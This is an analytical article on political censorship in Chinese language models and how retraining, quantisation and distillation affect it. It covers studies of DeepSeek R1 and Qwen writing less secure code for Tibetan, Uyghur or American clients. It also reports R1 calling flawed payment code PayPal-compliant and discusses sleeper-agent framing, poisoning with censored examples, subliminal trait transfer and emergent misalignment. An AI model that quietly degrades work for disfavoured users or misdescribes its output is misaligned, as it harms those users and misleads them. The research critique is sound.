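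Storing weights in fewer bits is called *quantisation*. Companies do it to save memory and running costs, and they expect the model to behave almost the same. The researchers did not trace the cause of the refusals inside the model, but rounding is a likely explanation. Suppose a weight was 0.512 in DeepSeek's model and retraining moved it to 0.514. If the compressed format can only store steps of 0.01, both values become 0.51, and the retraining has no effect on that weight. Retraining that consists of many small changes could lose many of them this way, while the larger changes that installed the policy survive.

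Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model during development, but its own service was running the 8-bit version. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the same service, possibly because they tested it after the fix or used the full-sized model. A business that buys a retrained model therefore needs to test the exact version it will run.

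The episode also suggests that retraining covered up the policy without fully erasing it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". That description fits the 70-billion-parameter model well, because retraining changed its answers completely, but a routine compression step then brought many of the old ones back.

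### What an unchanged score can hide

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed AI models, has made bigger claims than Perplexity did. It released *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, a modified version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The company claims that the model answers harmless questions about Chinese politics, still refuses harmful requests, scores effectively the same as the original on benchmarks, and behaves the same on every prompt unrelated to sensitive Chinese topics. Nobody could check the last claim in full, and benchmark scores are poor evidence for it.

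An experiment by Naseh and colleagues, which added a policy instead of removing one, shows why. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 examples of reasoning mixed with up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. They then asked it 200 new questions about Taiwan and tested it on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| | No censored examples | 30 censored examples |
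|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| MATH-500 | 84.6% | 81.2% |

Two scores rose slightly and one fell. The scores gave no sign that the model trained with 30 censored examples now censored 191 of the 200 questions about Taiwan. It had also become more likely to censor other Chinese subjects. Even on questions about biology, chemistry and physics, which have nothing to do with Taiwan, it more often answered without reasoning first, though the answers weren't necessarily wrong.

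If installing a policy can have side effects that benchmarks miss, so can removing one. The AIME has only 30 problems, and the number solved ranged from three to seven across versions of the model with no clear trend, so a small loss of mathematical skill would be impossible to detect. Benchmarks also miss behaviour they don't test, such as R1 writing less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet, which CrowdStrike reported.

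### Whose answers replace the old ones

A company that retrains a model chooses the new answers the model learns. When Perplexity retrained R1, its experts decided which 300 subjects the model had censored. The company then chose the answers to train on and decided what would count as evasive in the tests.

For many questions this hardly matters, because the answers, such as Xi Jinping's job or the date of the Tiananmen massacre, aren't matters of opinion. But two companies that promise to remove Chinese censorship can have different aims. Perplexity promises factual answers, whereas Multiverse Computing promises "balanced, objective answers that present multiple relevant perspectives". Asked whether the army killed protesters in 1989, a factual model should answer yes. A balanced one might present the government's account as one perspective among several, which the censors would probably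 prefer to a plain yes.

Taiwan's status is harder, because part of the dispute is over what makes a state, which facts alone can't settle. Whatever the model answers, someone chose the answer or the text it came from. Perplexity's retraining targeted subjects that China censors, so it wasn't designed to correct any American or European slant on other subjects that R1 picked up from its training text.

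A user may even know less about the new policy than about the old one. DeepSeek doesn't publish its political training data, but anyone can read the Chinese regulations it has to follow and see which conclusions they forbid. Nobody outside Perplexity can inspect the sources of its replacement answers in the same way.

### Why CTGT's student did not deny the camps

Distillation seems to offer a way around this, because the student can start from a model that never had the Chinese policy. In CTGT's experiment, the obvious example, the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the student described them. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla on the forum Hacker News, explained the design in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, and his explanation makes the difference between the two models much easier to understand.

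The student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT trained it on financial reasoning data that contained nothing politically sensitive about China, so the data included no DeepSeek answers about Uyghurs, Taiwan or the Communist Party. When the student described the camps, it almost certainly gave the answer it would have given without this training.

One of CTGT's 152 pairs of questions matched the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. The four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100. A large gap between the scores within pairs would show a problem specific to China, not a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. On the main political questions, the teacher had a gap of about 45 points, and every student's gap was within one point of that of the model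 it started from.

There is little doubt that the teacher is censored. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist with political influence campaigns, included 50 well-founded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the requests about benign claims but only 18 percent of those about China, the largest drop among 19 models. A hosting service's filter can produce a gap like this, but CTGT ran the weights on its own machines after a hosting service blocked some of its questions, so the 45-point gap it measured must come from the weights.

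Several readers on Hacker News objected that the result was obvious. One compared it to training a model on forestry and finding that it hadn't learned political censorship. Another replied that the test deliberately avoided political data, which would have let the student copy the censorship directly. Both are right. The experiment tests whether a student can pick up a policy from data that doesn't mention it, which is worth knowing. It doesn't show whether distilling a Chinese model is safe in general, although the post's title implies that it does.

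A company that sells distilled models would have more teacher models to choose from if Chinese ones were found to be harmless. Semafor reports that companies in regulated industries have hesitated to use anything based on a Chinese model because they fear skewed answers. Gorlla also wants to influence the debate in Washington over restricting Chinese models, and he told Semafor that American officials had shown interest in the findings.

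CTGT didn't remove any censorship, because its student model had no Chinese censorship to begin with. Semafor's reporter concluded from the experiment that if censorship is so easy to remove, other safeguards must be too. That may be true, but this experiment is no evidence for it.

### Subliminal learning

The worry that a political policy could pass from one model to another through finance problems comes from *Subliminal Learning*, a paper that readers cited in the discussion of CTGT's work. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, even after the researchers had filtered out every reference to the trait. But as one reader pointed out, this happened only when the teacher and student came from the same model family, and they probably had to start from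 the same weights.

A toy example shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its answer to a finance question is a + b, and its answer to a political question is b. The teacher is this model after political training has raised b to 3, which also shifts its finance answer from 2 to 4.

The student is a fresh copy of the starting model, trained only on the teacher's finance answer, so it has to raise a + b from 2 to 4. Ordinary training changes the two weights equally, because each has the same effect on the answer, so both end up at 2. This moves the student's political answer from 1 to 2, halfway to the teacher's 3, although its training included no political questions.

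The same training does not pull a student with a different starting point towards the teacher's political answer. If the student starts with a = 5 and b = 1, its finance answer is 6, and training it towards 4 lowers both weights by 1. Its political answer then falls from 1 to 0, which is further from the teacher's.

The same reasoning works with billions of weights, as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that political training made to the teacher's weights, and let J list how much each weight affects some unrelated answer. If a student has the same starting weights, one step of training on the teacher's answer moves its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that movement and Δ is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or, if the political training left the unrelated answer unchanged, stays where it is. If the starting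 weights differ, the step also corrects differences that have nothing to do with politics, so the student is no longer guaranteed to avoid moving away from the teacher's political change.

OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their models separately, so this reasoning predicts CTGT's result, as Gorlla acknowledged. He expects transfer to be more likely when the teacher and student are both Chinese models, and CTGT plans to try a Qwen model next. But Alibaba trained Qwen separately too, so it doesn't share DeepSeek's starting weights even though both developers are Chinese. A Qwen student would also already have Alibaba's policy, so CTGT would have to compare it carefully with the original Qwen model. A better test would use a student that started from DeepSeek's own weights before DeepSeek added the policy.

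Hidden signals like the owl numbers pass only between a teacher and student that share a starting model, but a student of any origin could learn a slant that is visible in the text. Semafor gives the example of a financial model asked to describe risk in the Chinese property sector. If a DeepSeek teacher played down that risk in its answers, the student could learn to do the same. CTGT's training data left out such material, so it couldn't show whether this happens.

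Many companies build directly on the Chinese weights instead of distilling. The coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model, and was criticised for it in March. Such a model starts with the whole policy, and the company has to find out how much of the policy its own training has removed.

### What R1's own students inherited

DeepSeek itself ran a much larger distillation. It used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama. Researchers disagree sharply about how much of R1's political policy carried over to the smaller models.

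| Study | Students tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All six | Censored 0.15 to 0.30% of the prompts that R1 had censored |
| *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Refused a wide range of topics sensitive to the Party |
| Cyberey and Evans | Three based on Qwen | Left their reasoning blank on 60 to 75% of sensitive prompts |
| Frank | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Gave propaganda in 78% of Chinese-language answers |

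Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A model can skip its reasoning and still answer, or repeat the official account without refusing. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* also searches for refused topics, so it can find many without showing how often an ordinary user would encounter one. But the largest student appears in both of the first two rows, and it is hard to see how it could censor 0.15 percent of more than 10,000 prompts and also refuse to discuss Taiwan, human rights and Covid.

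The results may differ because of how the models' reasoning was started. In the other studies, the distilled models usually left their reasoning blank when they refused. In the test by Naseh and colleagues, they almost never left it blank, and most of their few refusals came after some reasoning. Software that runs a reasoning model can start the reasoning for it, which makes a blank much less likely, and R1's own censorship largely disappeared once it had begun to reason. If the researchers' software did this, the distilled models could have inherited most of R1's policy and still scored close to zero. This is only a guess, but running the same prompts through the same models with and without that step could settle it.

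It is also unclear where the Qwen-based students got any policy they inherited. In Frank's study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda even more often than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, so the student's slant may have come from Alibaba's training. The Llama-based student is a better test, because Meta had no reason to teach Llama the Party line. *Discovering Forbidden Topics* ran the same search on Llama 3.3, the model this student was built from, and found it willing to discuss the topics the student refused. The refusals must therefore have come from DeepSeek's training.

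An American student model can therefore inherit a Chinese policy. The apparent conflict with CTGT probably comes from a difference in the data. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included some censored answers, which a student can copy whatever its starting weights. Aleph Alpha gave a similar explanation for the Party line in Nvidia's Nemotron model.

A company that distils a Chinese model can therefore protect itself by removing the teacher's political answers from the training data, but it would have to be thorough. In the Taiwan experiment, ten of R1's censored answers among about 1,000 examples were enough to make the student give censored answers to 82 percent of new questions about Taiwan. When Naseh and colleagues replaced those ten answers with a standard refusal, the figure rose to 98.5 percent. The student was a small Chinese model and may have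 been unusually easy to influence. Even so, if a filter let through one censored answer in every hundred examples, the student could learn most of the policy.

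## When political training affects unrelated work

A company that uses a Chinese model just to write software can reasonably ignore the model's answers about Tiananmen only if political training didn't affect the model's other skills. Researchers test this by giving a model the same programming task many times, changing only the client named in the instructions, and comparing the security of the code. If the model's imposed values and its skills were separate, adding the word "Tibet" to the instructions would not affect how secure the code is.

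Political slant can appear in routine work. Vals AI, for example, found an image model inserting official Chinese terminology about Taiwan. A user can read such wording and object to it, but a security flaw in a long program is much harder to notice.

### The Tibet effect in DeepSeek's R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the best-known test of this kind. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and then named a client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which produced 30,250 answers.

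Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This AI judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human's scores for 85 of the answers. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. But code for a Tibetan client may well mention Tibet, and 85 answers are too few to show whether the judge scored such code differently.

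When the prompt named no client, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. Lawfare reports a rate of 16 percent for one Western open-source model, so R1 was competent at programming in general. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", a generous description of a 43 percent relative increase. The Tibetan client would get about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though R1 would still write acceptable code for it most of the time.

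Some of the failures were serious. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that exposed secret values in plain text and wasn't valid in the programming language it used, yet R1 described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers used a prompt that combined several sensitive terms to request a website for Uyghurs. R1 built a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's site instead.

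R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, whereas Western models almost always complied. Before refusing with a stock apology, it often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, sometimes including pieces of code. R1 evidently had the skill to write the program, so the refusals show that the policy extends to programming requests, but not that it has damaged R1's programming ability. Only the insecure code, if the effect is real, would show that the two are entangled.

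CrowdStrike reports largely the same results, often more extreme, for the 70-billion-parameter student model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. That would be remarkable, because the student could only have picked up the effect from R1's outputs. The obvious control is the original Llama model. CrowdStrike tested a Western model of the same size but doesn't name it, and it gives no figures for the student.

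### How much of this could be luck

The Tibet result depends on a small number of programs. If the rate comes from the planned 250 answers, 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate, so the whole difference is about 20. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such rates typically varies by chance, is roughly:

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

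The observed difference of 0.082 is about 2.2 standard errors. If the client made no difference, a gap at least that big in either direction would turn up about 3 percent of the time. That would be respectable evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only Tibet, but it compared about 120 clients with the baseline, so we should expect three or four such gaps by chance alone. A common correction divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.04 percent. The Tibet result on its own, at about 3 percent, is far from meeting that threshold.

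This calculation is rough because it treats the 250 answers as independent, when they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. Comparing the two conditions task by task might make the difference clearer or show that two or three unusual tasks account for all of it. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant, but it gives no p-values and doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

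CrowdStrike's best defence is that the bad results form a pattern. The names it links to less secure code are Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all of which the Party regards as sensitive. If the results were due to luck, some of the worst should have involved the American retailers or European carmakers that were also on the list. This is a good argument if the complete results show the same pattern. But CrowdStrike published the list of clients without the rate for each one, so Uren's suspicion that the company picked out the most striking cases is still hard to dismiss.

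The Tibet comparison also changes two things. The baseline prompt mentioned no client, whereas the other mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system. A fairer baseline would mention an industrial control system but no location. The rate for clients "run by the Islamic State", which CrowdStrike also tested, would be just as useful. If R1 wrote equally poor code for them, the cause might be a general tendency to write worse code for disreputable clients, and its Chinese political rules would matter only because they led it to treat Tibetans and Uyghurs as disreputable.

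### American clients and Qwen3-Coder

The closest study to a replication is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In May 2026, the consultancy tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using the same sentence pattern as CrowdStrike. It asked each model to build an internal administration tool, once for no particular client and once for an American government agency. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130 percent higher when the client was the agency. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20 percent or less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

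Kimi's results are evidence against the theory that political training generally makes a model's code worse. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Kimi refused 32 percent of programming tasks on subjects sensitive in China, yet it wrote the most secure code of the five models tested, which were four Chinese models and Claude. MiniMax refused 80 percent of those tasks, more than any other model, but its code was only slightly worse when written for an American agency. Four Chinese models are too few to establish a relationship, but these results give no sign that the models with the strictest policies write the worst code.

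Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists Tibet, Uyghur and Falun Gong clients among its 27 conditions but gives no vulnerability figures for them, so it neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's main finding. The 130 percent figure comes from a single task, and Booz Allen repeated its key tests at most 15 times each. Because of refusals, it could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities.

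Parts of the appendix are also carelessly written. According to its text, the Chinese models refused every request involving China and accepted every matching request involving Russia, but its chart shows a refusal rate of 8 percent for DeepSeek. Booz Allen, a contractor to the American government, recommends that the government ban these models, and it promotes its own ability to evaluate them. But it admits that it has no proof of intentional flaws and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

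*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a more careful measurement by Hirundo, an Israeli start-up. Hirundo asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build a web service where users sign up, log in and store a secret. It then tested the programs with BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, which runs each program and attacks it. A program counted as exploitable if at least one attack worked, so the result didn't depend on an AI judge.

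Hirundo had the model build 190 apps each for an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. The neutral cases were 190 apps for a football fan club and 190 with no client named. The model also built smaller sets of apps from prompts that asked for secure code. The rates below come from Luria and from *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, a summary on the news site anoni.net.

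| Flaw | Client | Comparison client | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | American defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% | 19% |
| Any user can read everyone's secrets | Hong Kong democracy group: nearly half | Neutral: about a third | 28% |
| Exploitable, despite a request for secure code | American defence contractor: 74% | Neutral: 59% | 27% |

Most of these apps were insecure whoever they were for. The model is small, and even a neutral client had about a one in three chance of getting an app that leaked its users' secrets. The American and Chinese contractors differed by about 21 apps out of 190. By the same rough arithmetic, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Hirundo could have compared several other pairs of clients, so this result alone would not be convincing. But the third comparison used separate apps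 and also came out worse for the American contractor, so luck is a less likely explanation.

The choice of task is a bigger limitation. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports that Hirundo picked the task from a sample of 11 because it had the clearest gap, and deliberately chose extreme examples of clients. These choices are sensible for finding an effect worth studying, but they can't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary programming. If Hirundo also counted the runs it had used to choose the task, the figures would exaggerate the gap.

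Hirundo publishes a modified version of the model and sells this kind of repair, so it benefits from showing that the fault is serious and that it can fix it. By 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American clients, which is some corroboration, but they measured security so differently that their effect sizes can't be compared.

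### Sabotage, association or context

Developers could in principle train a model to write weak code for their government's opponents. Luria goes well beyond the evidence in calling the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors" and comparing the model to a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. According to anoni.net's summary, Hirundo acknowledges in its own appendix that the study can't determine whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Booz Allen found no backdoors, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce insecure code.

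The small size of the effect also makes sabotage less likely. In Hirundo's test, even the favoured Chinese contractor got an exploitable app 59 percent of the time, so a saboteur would have gained little. This argument isn't conclusive, because a saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easier to deny.

CrowdStrike thinks the effect is more likely to be accidental. If R1's political training taught it to associate Falun Gong and Uyghurs with something bad, those names in a prompt might lead it to behave badly in other ways, such as writing careless code. CrowdStrike suggests this could be *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

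The term "emergent misalignment" comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave malicious advice and hostile opinions on subjects unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, it gave hostile answers only after that trigger.

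The version with a trigger resembles CrowdStrike's finding, since R1 supposedly writes worse code only when a prompt contains certain names. But Betley and colleagues trained their models to harm users, whereas DeepSeek presumably trained R1 to refuse some questions and give approved answers to others. A model could learn to avoid the subject of Tibet without learning to harm Tibetans. The experiment makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that political training has this effect.

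A simpler possibility is that any description of a client changes the code a model writes. Models learn to imitate text, and software for a volunteer group probably tends to be less secure than software for a bank. Hirundo compared the Hong Kong democracy group with a football club and with no client, but neither comparison separates the effect of the group's particular politics from the effect of its being a political campaign. A better comparison would be a campaign group that Beijing has no reason to dislike, such as one for Catalan independence.

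Claude's result is good evidence for this explanation. Its vulnerability score fell by 18 percent when the client was an American agency, and no Chinese policy could have caused that. CrowdStrike reasons that naming an irrelevant client would not change an unbiased model's code at all, but probably no model meets that standard. A useful test would check whether politically sensitive names change the code more than other names do.

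Other rules may affect the code too. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax M2.5 to write air-defence software, the model cited a rule against helping with "military or warfare activities" in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway. The code tried to load six software packages that didn't exist. One example can't show that the rule caused the errors, but it suggests that a general safety rule could make a defence contractor's code worse. Hirundo's comparison between American and Chinese contractors helps here because a rule against all military work should affect both.

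None of the three studies compares a model with and without its political training while keeping everything else the same, so none can establish the cause. A small version of that experiment would be easy to run because Naseh and colleagues already have matching models trained with and without R1's censored answers about Taiwan. If the censored model wrote worse code for a Taiwanese company and the uncensored model did not, the political training would have to be the cause.

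### When moral judgement affects ratings of grammar

CrowdStrike's explanation assumes that a model's attitude to a client can affect how it handles something unrelated. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found this kind of confusion in simpler tasks. They wrote sentences describing 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People rated all 68 sentences for either morality or grammar. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so people could recognise that a sentence was grammatical even when it described a terrible act.

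Many models were worse at keeping grammar ratings separate from moral ones. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to +10, the model gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77. It gave a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29. Bad grammar did not lower the moral ratings.

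Cho and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.40 in Qwen2.5 7B when they chose sentences so that those with errors were no less predictable to the model than those without. They were testing whether the model might simply rate anything unusual lower, since sentences about cruelty and sentences with errors are both rare in training text.

Cho and colleagues also tested judgements of economic worth by adding an irrelevant object to each action. In one sentence, a nurse wears a $25 Casio watch while the speaker donates a kidney, and in another the watch is a $7,500 Omega. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only 0.24 with the real prices. This result is less convincing than the one about grammar because the models had to rate the economic value of the whole sentence, and a donated kidney is arguably worth more than either watch. The researchers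 also used shop prices as the correct answers and didn't give people the same task, so people might have been confused too.

The study is about morality, not politics. The confusion doesn't depend on Chinese policy, since Google's Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.40 between moral and grammatical ratings, close to those of the Qwen models. The grammar effect was largely confined to open models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano also mixed moral and economic value. Larger models were not generally better at keeping the judgements apart. Models from the same family tended to have similar results, so Cho and colleagues suspect that something in how developers train them matters more than size.

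A model that misjudges grammar in this way may still write grammatically about terrible events, because rating a sentence is a different task from writing one. Still, the study makes it more plausible that a model could treat a disapproved client's code differently without anyone planning it.

Cho and colleagues report that they could repair the confusion by ablating the moral direction. Removing the direction once gave unreliable results, so they doubled the strength of the ablation, which reverses the moral component instead of deleting it. This improved the models' grammar ratings but made their moral ratings agree less with people's.

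### What removal does to the rest of the model

Hirundo's repair is the most direct test of whether removing a political policy changes the code a model writes. Hirundo used what it calls behavioural unlearning, further training meant to remove one behaviour and keep the model's other abilities. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. After this training, none of the three security gaps in the table was statistically significant.

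Luria concludes that the model's political alignment caused the gaps and that removing it eliminated them. But a gap can stop being statistically significant without clearly shrinking. Even if the difference between the American and Chinese contractors had fallen from 11 points to zero, a change that large would occur by chance more than 10 percent of the time with groups of 190 apps.

Hirundo also needed a control: retraining the model on something unrelated to politics. Casademunt and colleagues found that even training on ordinary chat can weaken a political policy. Any retraining might also change how a model writes code for particular clients, so without that control, Hirundo can't rule out that the improvement came from retraining in general.

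According to anoni.net, one significant gap remained after the repair. In one of the other comparisons, the modified model still wrote worse code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as a shift in the effect from the client's country to its type of organisation. If so, part of the original gap may have been unrelated to politics, as the explanation based on ordinary context would predict.

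On ten other programming tasks, the modified model produced working apps and exploitable apps at about the same rates as the original. This suggests that the removal did little harm and that the political training had not made the model a worse programmer in general. If it had, removing its effects might have improved the results. Measuring directly how much political training harms a model's other abilities would require two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Naseh and colleagues made that comparison on a small scale in their Taiwan experiment and found little change in benchmark scores.

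Nous Research, an American AI company, makes an even stronger claim about removal. It retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million tokens, which reduced propaganda in the model's answers from 22 to 1 percent, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. Nous describes the bias as a thin, late layer that it could remove "without disturbing anything underneath". Its evidence for this is its own test of how well the model carries out tasks as an agent, but such benchmarks can miss narrower side effects.

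Some apparent side effects of removal might also come from the method used, as may have happened when Frank ablated Qwen3-8B. To find out whether a removal is clean in the third sense, a tester has to run the same tasks for many different clients on the original model, the modified model, and a model retrained for an unrelated purpose.

If such a test confirmed Hirundo's result, customers would welcome a model with fewer political restrictions and more secure code. But it would also mean that the model's political rules were not separate from its programming, since changing its answers about China would have changed the programs it wrote for an American contractor. The next removal of political restrictions might make some other skill worse, and a company that tested only political answers and average programming scores would miss it.

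## Whether a neutral account is left once the policy is gone

Suppose the developer's policy is removed perfectly, so that the model no longer repeats Beijing's line and still writes code as well as before for every client. If someone asks it what happened in Beijing in June 1989, it still has to choose what to include, what to call the event, and which witnesses to rely on most. Removing the policy doesn't settle those choices. Whether a model could make them without taking sides depends on whether anyone can describe the world without also judging it, which is an old question in philosophy.

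### The case for keeping facts and values apart

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. On the usual reading, he means that no set of purely factual statements implies a moral conclusion. "Soldiers shot unarmed people" doesn't imply that the soldiers acted wrongly without a further premise, such as "shooting unarmed people is wrong". If Hume is right, people who disagree about every moral question could still accept the same list of facts. A neutral model would state those facts and leave the moral judgments to the reader.

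The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom was arguing against the assumption that a very intelligent machine would automatically be wise or kind. Applied to politics, the thesis implies that knowing a great deal doesn't force a system to side with the Communist Party or with its critics.

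The orthogonality thesis holds that for every level of intelligence and every goal, some possible system has both. It doesn't show that imposed values can be cleanly removed from a system that already exists, just as being able to bake a cake with any amount of sugar doesn't mean you can take the sugar out of a finished one.

Under the thesis, a model could also have any goal, so a well-informed model could favour Beijing and an equally well-informed one could favour Washington. This is not evidence that a model could favour nobody. Hume's gap has a similar limit, because it concerns what follows from a list of facts, not which facts belong on it.

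### Do language models keep the two apart?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calculates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, too many for any computer to compare. A system that works has to ignore nearly all of them, so it needs a way to tell what is relevant, and Heylighen holds that relevance depends on values. Animals evolved the two together, and their eyes pick out food and danger instead of recording a neutral scene.

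A language model learns from human text what is relevant and which continuations are plausible. People mostly write things their readers find acceptable, so the model learns their values along with their knowledge. In Heylighen's example, a model completing "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "morally wrong" because "OK" is so improbable.

The argument shows that a model needs some preferences, since without them it would output noise, but not that it needs any particular ones. Heylighen counts about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves in chess, yet chess programs play very well by selecting moves only for their relevance to winning. He could reply that chess is a closed world and that open-ended work needs something much closer to the full range of human values, but how much of that range it needs has to be tested by experiment. The models that Betley and colleagues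 trained to write insecure code also gave hostile opinions and malicious advice in fluent English, so a model can at least stay fluent after a large change in its values.

Some of Heylighen's own remarks also count against his view. He accepts that developers have to teach models to reject unethical requests, and that they can retrain a model that keeps making the same moral mistake. He also notes that one model's answers to different prompts can seem to imply inconsistent values. If the same weights can produce answers with different values depending on the prompt, knowledge and values can be separated at least to that extent.

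The grammar ratings that Cho and colleagues collected are better evidence for Heylighen's conclusion, because some models clearly let a moral judgement affect a factual one. A modest version of his view seems right. Removing a developer's policy uncovers the preferences that the model learned from its training text, not a neutral account.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Hume's neutral list has to consist of words, and Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that many ordinary words, which philosophers call *thick*, describe and judge at the same time. A historian who calls a king "cruel" tells the reader how the king behaved and condemns him with the same word.

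The standard reply, which R. M. Hare defended, is to separate the word's description from the speaker's disapproval. "Cruel" would then mean "causing great suffering", plus disapproval, and a neutral writer could keep the description and drop the disapproval. Putnam answered that the description doesn't pick out the right cases. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused great suffering but were not usually cruel. One has to understand what people are condemning when they use the word to know where it applies. Pekka Väyrynen argued in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the condemnation often isn't part of a thick word's meaning, and that speakers merely convey it by choosing the word.

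"Massacre" is a thick word because it both describes a killing and condemns the killers. It fits when the victims couldn't defend themselves, so most battles aren't called massacres, even though armies kill large numbers of people in battle. A writer can avoid the word with little loss by reporting that soldiers fired on crowds of unarmed people and killed hundreds. So even if Putnam is right about meaning, a model can usually replace a thick word with a longer, flatter description.

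Flat language isn't automatically neutral, though. The Chinese government's preferred term for the events of 1989, "political disturbance", insults no one, but a reader who knew only that phrase wouldn't guess that anybody died.

### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

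A model faces the same decision whenever it can state a claim or leave it out. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, a the cost of stating a falsehood and b the cost of omitting a truth. Stating the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and omitting it has an expected cost of pb. Stating it is therefore better when:

p > a / (a + b)

If leaving out a truth is as bad as stating a falsehood, the threshold for stating a claim is 50 percent. If stating a falsehood is nine times worse, the threshold is 90 percent. Two models might have the same evidence that a claim, such as that an official ordered a particular arrest, is 80 percent likely to be true. The model with the lower threshold states it, and the model with the higher one leaves it out.

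A developer could hide a whole political policy in how much evidence its model requires before stating a claim. The model could require near certainty for anything that embarrasses one government and ordinary evidence for claims about every other, without ever stating a falsehood. An outsider could catch this only by comparing how the model treats equally well-supported claims about different governments.

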